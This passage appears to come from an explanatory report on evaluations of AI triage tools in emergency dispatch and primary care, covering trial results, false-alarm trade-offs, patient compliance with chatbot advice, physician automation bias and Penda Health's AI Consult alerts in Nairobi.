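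| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 0.4% | 55.8% |
| Model | 85.0% | 2.6% | 17.8% |

The model found about 83 more cardiac arrests and raised nearly 3,700 more false alarms, or 44 for each extra arrest. It raised an alarm on only 2.6% of calls without an arrest, but because arrests are rare, more than four in five of its alarms were false.

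In the trial, a computer randomly decided whether dispatchers would see an alert for each call the model flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 7 percentage points.

The trial had little chance of detecting the effect it was designed to detect. The team had chosen the sample size to detect a 10-point improvement in recognition, the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

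The alerts didn't make dispatchers faster either. In the group with alerts, the model flagged an arrest after 1.39 minutes on average, but dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise one. They began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised the 54 arrests they missed across the two groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who weren't in cardiac arrest. That is 28 for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances overall. The extra responses may be justified, since few emergencies are as urgent as a cardiac arrest. But recognising an arrest doesn't always save the patient, and the calculation doesn't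 include delays to other callers.

The trial can't show how the alerts affected over-triage. By design, the team removed false alarms from the analysis after randomisation, and these made up most of the 4,588 excluded calls. The main result therefore compares only missed arrests, and it wouldn't reflect any increase in needless ambulances sent by dispatchers who saw alerts.

### Which patient gets the first ambulance?

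*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions, only one of them a randomised trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in Uppsala and Västmanland, Sweden, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. Dispatchers in the trial had to rank patients, which removes the need for a threshold.

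The study covered moments when at least two adults were waiting for an ambulance and one became free. Nurses had already judged that none of these patients needed lights and sirens. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen. In half of the situations, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. In the other half, it showed neither. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses and decided which patient got the ambulance.

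The model used 2,367 pieces of information, mostly words from the nurses' notes and answers to standard questions. It predicted four outcomes: abnormal findings when the ambulance arrived, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The risk score combined the four predictions with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

Spangler and colleagues judged the decisions by the National Early Warning Score, which rates how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. They chose it partly because it differs from the outcomes the model had learned to predict. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied.

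Dispatchers with the risk scores decided correctly in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% without them, or about one more correct decision in every 17. Each wrong decision in these situations under-triages one patient and over-triages another, so a better ranking reduces both errors, and the improvement can't be the result of more caution.

The result may still be partly due to chance, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63 and only just excludes no effect. The team stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one member had to finish a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 would have been too few, since the standard formula requires about 2,700 for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point improvement the team expected.

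Vital signs are also an imperfect standard, because the patient who waits has them measured later and may have got worse by then, which can make a correct decision look wrong. This affects both groups of situations, so it shouldn't favour the model, but it makes the percentages less reliable. The trial's main result also doesn't show whether patients did better. These were low-priority patients, and reaching the sicker one first may rarely change their outcomes.

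### The Turkish study of 18,000 patients

Boğa (2026) reports a far larger effect in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, a study from Istanbul. It compared three groups of 6,000 adults, triaged with Infermedica (a commercial program), the Emergency Severity Index, or the Manchester Triage System (a set of flowcharts common in Europe). The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the Emergency Severity Index. The program's maker, also called Infermedica, advertises the 61% figure and notes that it neither conducted nor sponsored the study.

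The design doesn't support a claim that the software saved lives. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups before treatment. Boğa describes randomly selecting 18,000 patients from hospital records covering 23 days in autumn 2024, then dividing them among the three systems. The study excluded patients who returned during that period or whom the hospital later transferred, and nurses could not have known at triage who those patients would be. Yet the paper also states that nurses triaged each patient with the assigned system.

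The paper describes its patients as randomised but its design as observational, and the ethics approval adds to the confusion. A committee for non-interventional research approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the visits, and waived consent because the study used routine data with no intervention "beyond standard care". But the hospital's standard care was a three-colour scale, which was not one of the systems compared.

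The three groups weren't alike. Boğa sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs, symptoms and likely diagnosis, using the same definitions for every group. There were 593 poor-risk patients in the Infermedica group, 613 in the Emergency Severity Index group and 1,198 in the Manchester group. Randomly allocating 6,000 people to each group would almost never produce differences this large. If the Manchester group really had twice as many gravely ill patients, more of its patients would have died under any triage system.

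The number of deaths implied by the paper's results is hard to believe. Its text and tables give odds ratios but not the number of deaths. A narrow confidence interval requires many deaths, and the reported interval (0.32 to 0.47) implies that roughly 370 of the 6,000 Manchester patients died in the emergency department. That is about 6%, even though the study excluded patients with unstable vital signs.

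Other figures have problems too. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 cases from each group, and the reported error rate for Infermedica is 0.93%, which would be 2.8 of the 300 patients. But the table lists 57 errors among 6,000, as if the reviewers had read every record. In the satisfaction survey, every score was at least 8 out of 10 in the Infermedica group and at most 8 in the Manchester group.

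The same author had already compared two of these scales at the same hospital, in partly overlapping weeks. The results in Boğa (2025), in *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes*, are very different:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait, Emergency Severity Index | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Average wait, Manchester | 45 minutes | 35 minutes |
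| High resource use, Emergency Severity Index | 1.5% | 41.4% |
| High resource use, Manchester | 19.6% | 48.7% |
| Triage errors, Manchester | 8.6% | 2.7% |

Different definitions might explain the last three rows, but not the waiting times. The 2025 paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table has 59 deaths with the Emergency Severity Index and 170 with the Manchester system, while another has 122 and 328. Either pair gives an odds ratio of about 0.35, but the abstract reports 0.72.

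Boğa warns that the 2026 study can't establish cause and effect, and lists the single hospital and the staff's enthusiasm for new software among its limits. A bigger problem is that nobody has reconciled these numbers with the hospital's records. Until somebody does, the study is no evidence that AI triage reduces deaths.

### Where the false-alarm headline came from

On 20 October 2026, Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, wrote in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) that algorithms spot critically ill patients better than standard triage but "come with a high operational tax". He was summarising the review that Ashour and colleagues had published the day before.

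Ashour and colleagues found 27 studies and combined the results of four that used AI to predict critical care or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, but the four studies differed so much that a new hospital could expect anything from about 0.80 to 0.92. In four direct comparisons, the AI's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

These results show good discrimination and agree with what Nover and colleagues found. But they come mostly from past records, and don't show that any department caught a deteriorating patient sooner. The review lists poor reporting of calibration and too little testing on outside data among the studies' main weaknesses.

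The second half of the headline repeats the review's projection of 45 to 120 extra false alarms per 10,000 visits, not an observed result. Yeşil's article mentions "operational modeling" but then describes a "surge" that could overload trauma bays. Even the highest projection is 1.2% of visits, far below the share that nurses already over-triage.

AI doesn't necessarily raise more false alarms. In the comparison by Nover and colleagues, the model did better on both under-triage and over-triage. In Copenhagen, the model raised more false alarms than the dispatchers because of where its threshold was set.

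### Did anyone set the trade-off in advance?

To set an acceptable trade-off, a team has to write down before the study either how many false alarms it would accept for each extra emergency found or the highest rate of each error it would tolerate. None of the evaluations above reports doing this.

Some studies came close to stating a cost ratio between under-triage and over-triage. Blomberg and colleagues fixed the alert threshold beforehand, but not how many needless ambulances would be too many. Spangler and colleagues fixed the weights in their risk score, but those weights reflect how much each outcome counts, not how bad each error is. The thresholds in the tool that Taylor and colleagues tested must imply some cost ratio, but Levin and colleagues, who developed the tool, don't state one.

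The test on simulated patients was stricter than any of these because it set a maximum rate for each error. Copenhagen's emergency service could have set an equally simple limit beforehand, such as at most 20 needless emergency responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. By the team's calculation, obeying every alert would have led to 28, which fails a limit of 20 but passes a limit of 30. Anyone setting the limit now would already know whether the alerts would pass.

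## Do patients and clinicians act on the advice?

The figure of 28 needless responses for each extra cardiac arrest detected assumes that Copenhagen's dispatchers would act on every alert. In the trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts still missed 22 of the 318 arrests the model had flagged.

Good advice can end in bad care if patients or clinicians don't act on it. Ignoring bad advice can also protect a patient, as when someone goes to hospital although a chatbot wrongly told them to stay at home. People also affect the advice through the symptoms they mention or leave out. Error rates measured on complete written cases don't reflect any of these effects.

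### Patients follow reassurance more often than warnings

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on whether people follow chatbots' advice relies mostly on what they say they would do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers two automated triage tools, one built on a language model and one on a fixed questionnaire, and also reports only what users intended to do. The best records of what people actually do come from NHS 111, where human call handlers give the advice. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* compared that advice with the services callers used next.

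| Advice | NHS 111 callers who followed it | Language model users who intended to | Questionnaire users who intended to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look after yourself at home | 83% | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 42% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 69% | 11.5% | 4.9% |

All three groups followed self-care advice far more often than advice to go to the emergency department. Part of the gap in the NHS figures arises because a caller who does nothing counts as following self-care advice. Even so, 34% of callers NHS 111 advised to go to the emergency department used none of the services the study tracked. The ambulance figure is probably higher because the call handler can send an ambulance, whereas a chatbot user usually has to make another call.

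The language model's users seem more likely to follow the advice than the questionnaire's users, but survey response rates were only 31% for the language model and 6% for the questionnaire. People who ignored the advice may also have been less likely to respond.

If these rates apply to AI triage generally, under-triage does more harm than its error rate suggests, because most people whom a tool wrongly reassures will stay at home. Over-triage does less harm than its error rate suggests, because many people who are referred needlessly never go. But many people who are referred correctly don't go either. Those with real emergencies may be more willing to go because they feel worse, but the NHS figures don't separate them from people referred needlessly.

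Some people ignore emergency advice because they think the software is too cautious, according to *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*. They may still accept less drastic advice. In *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting in east midlands*, 7 of 8 patients followed advice to see a GP urgently, but only 16 of 40 followed advice to seek urgent or emergency care.

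### Four studies of real patients

Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that had followed real patients using AI triage in primary care. They found four, all of rule-based tools, so the results may not apply to language models.

| Study | Under-triage | Over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, 877 patients | 17.2% | 29% |
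| Canada, 581 patients | 2% | 27% (of the 281 emergency department patients) |
| Netherlands, 126 patients | 11% | 8% |
| United States, COVID-19 tool | 2 of 16 emergency visitors | Not reported |

The definitions of under-triage differ too much for a fair ranking. The Canadian team counted a case as under-triage only if the tool missed something urgent and could have caused harm by doing so. The Finnish team also counted milder errors, and classed 97.6% of the same assessments as safe. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got a safe triage rate of 90.8%, but the confidence interval runs from 31.9% to 99.5%, so the average is nearly useless.

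None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool, but the review's table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all of them. The Finnish team did examine 21 critical assessments and found no case where the tool had compromised a patient's safety.

In the American study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency visit within 48 hours. The true share may be much higher. The tool flagged 14 of the 16 people who did visit, and if those 14 were the other 47%, it flagged about 30 people in all. But the reported specificity of 76.2%, with its confidence interval, implies that it flagged about 150 people who didn't visit. The two figures may describe different groups of patients. Neither measures how many of the people who didn't visit needed emergency care.

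The review also reports that 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. This figure comes from the Dutch study, *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018). More than 4,000 people answered the app's questionnaire, but the team compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them, and the app over-triaged 10. The 60% therefore seems to represent six people, and nobody checked whether they followed the advice.

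Alamoudi and colleagues note that England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety.

### What people tell the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean and colleagues compared language models working alone with people using them. They asked 1,298 members of the public to decide whether and where to seek care in medical scenarios from a set of ten. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally consult.

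Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the models gave accurate triage advice on their own, but that their accuracy "dropped dramatically" when people supplied the information. According to a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

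Both the participants and the models were at fault. Participants left out details or misread the answers, while the models sometimes focused too much on a single term or answered similar descriptions inconsistently. The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, so they couldn't notice or mention anything that wasn't in the script. The models were also older than the ones people use now, but even a more capable model can't take an unreported symptom into account unless it asks about it.

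A simulation suggests that a patient's biased account reduces a model's diagnostic accuracy more than the conversational format does. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Each model diagnosed about as well in an ordinary conversation as from a single complete message, with accuracy differing by at most 6 percentage points. Accuracy fell markedly in all six when the simulated patient gave a biased account.

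Symptom checkers may avoid part of this problem because they ask fixed questions, so the user doesn't have to know which details matter. In a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues, a symptom checker raised laypeople's triage accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5% without increasing under-triage. This result is much better than Bean's, though both trials used written cases.

### From plans to visits

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the account of Kopka's trial. Its own study followed 1,470 real patients, all adults who used the symptom checker Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The app asked them what care they planned to seek, before and after the assessment. The team then looked up their visits and emailed those with none on record.

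A third of people reported a different plan for seeking care after the assessment, but most of the changes cancelled out. The share planning to see a GP rose from 17.8% to 19.7%, and the share planning to go to the emergency department from 9.4% to 10.8%.

People's behaviour changed far more than their plans. Among the 717 people whose first plan and later behaviour were recorded, 16.3% had planned to see a GP and 42.1% saw one. Fewer than half of people did what they said they would do after the assessment. The app did not show links to services, such as same-day appointments and video consultations, until after it had asked about plans a second time. Cotte and colleagues can't separate the effect of the links from that of the advice, but the timing suggests that easy booking mattered more.

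Of the 717 people, 96 had planned to go to the emergency department and 152 went, although the paper's discussion section describes a reduction in emergency visits. The increase may be good, since reviewers judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients hadn't originally planned to go. But the study had no control group, and some people may have gone because they got worse. It also lost track of about half its participants, and the rest were more likely to have wanted emergency care from the start.

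Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose less urgent care. Reviewers could judge 29 of these decisions and thought 27 were right. Of the other two patients, one had pneumonia and the other had a suspected broken wrist. Ada, the triage tool, had correctly recommended emergency care for both, but they were under-treated anyway. A study that recorded only where patients sought care would have counted both cases as errors by the tool.

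### When more warnings bring in fewer patients

Lower trust can cancel out a gain in sensitivity. In an illustrative example, two models each triage 1,000 people, 50 of whom have an emergency. The second model catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, so fewer people believe it.

| | Trusted model | More cautious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
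| People who follow emergency advice | 90% | 70% |
| Emergencies that reach hospital | 76.5% | 66.5% |
| Needless visits | 86 | 166 |

If everyone advised to stay at home does so, the share of emergencies that reach hospital is the sensitivity multiplied by the compliance rate. The more cautious model does worse on both under-triage and over-triage. It would get more emergencies to hospital than the other model only if at least 81% of people followed its advice.

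Low compliance alone doesn't justify referring more people. If 70% of people follow emergency advice, whatever the threshold for referral and whether or not they are ill, the expected benefit and expected harm of each referral both shrink by 30%, so the best threshold doesn't change. If extra false alarms also make people with emergencies less likely to go, each false alarm does more harm than one needless visit, and the threshold should be higher.

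None of these studies measured how compliance changes with the false-alarm rate, so the fall from 90% to 70% is a guess. It may be too steep for the public, since most people rarely ask a chatbot about a possible emergency and have far fewer false alarms to learn from than clinicians who see alerts all day.

### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians can also trust a model too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

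The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss might have been larger if everyone had.

The comparison group had correct advice, though, and the trial had no group without AI. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors harming the other group. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study of 46 physicians, found both help and harm. Whether the help outweighs the harm depends on how often the model is wrong.

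Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment had no unaided group either, but inexperienced radiologists working alone are very unlikely to have got four in five of those mammograms wrong.

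These studies tested diagnosis, but the same bias would weaken human review in triage. A nurse who sees the model's "level 4" before looking at the patient is less likely to catch a mistake than one who chooses a level first. A hospital could therefore ask nurses to record their own level before they see the model's.

A warning about the advice can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect such errors more easily than natural ones. In triage, models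 often make the same mistakes, so the signal could be green when all of them are wrong.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried to get clinicians to notice serious warnings without overwhelming them with minor ones. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes that clinical officers type during a visit. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and provide most primary care in Kenya. The tool gives one of three signals (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

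Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant that she "would have missed on any other day." But only red warnings interrupt the visit, so a yellow warning has no effect unless the clinician opens the bell.

Penda sets the alert thresholds in the prompt, using examples of what should trigger each colour. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule for patient history and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

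Red signals were still common after this tuning. Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, with half of the clinicians using AI Consult. At the start, about 45% of visits in the AI group had a red signal on the first check. Clinicians left many of these problems unresolved, and between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red signal, about the same as in the control group, where the software ran but showed clinicians nothing.

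This looks like alarm fatigue, in which staff ignore alarms because there are too many, but there were other causes. The software was slow at first, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda made the software faster, had colleagues coach each other, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended in red then fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the control group. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been chance, to 12.7%. Because the thresholds, speed and coaching all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed.

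OpenAI funded that study and helped to run it, and its main measure was physicians' ratings of the notes. A randomised trial that measured patient outcomes and had independent funding for its analysis would be more convincing. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, provides part of this by measuring what happened to patients. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Notes and treatment plans were better in the AI group, as in the earlier study.

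An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 42.7% of cases, so the panel must have objected to at least half of the partial responses too.

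Most of the alerts were right, but clinicians usually didn't act on them fully, which may be one reason better advice didn't clearly improve patients' health. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, the group in which ignoring a red alert would do the most harm.
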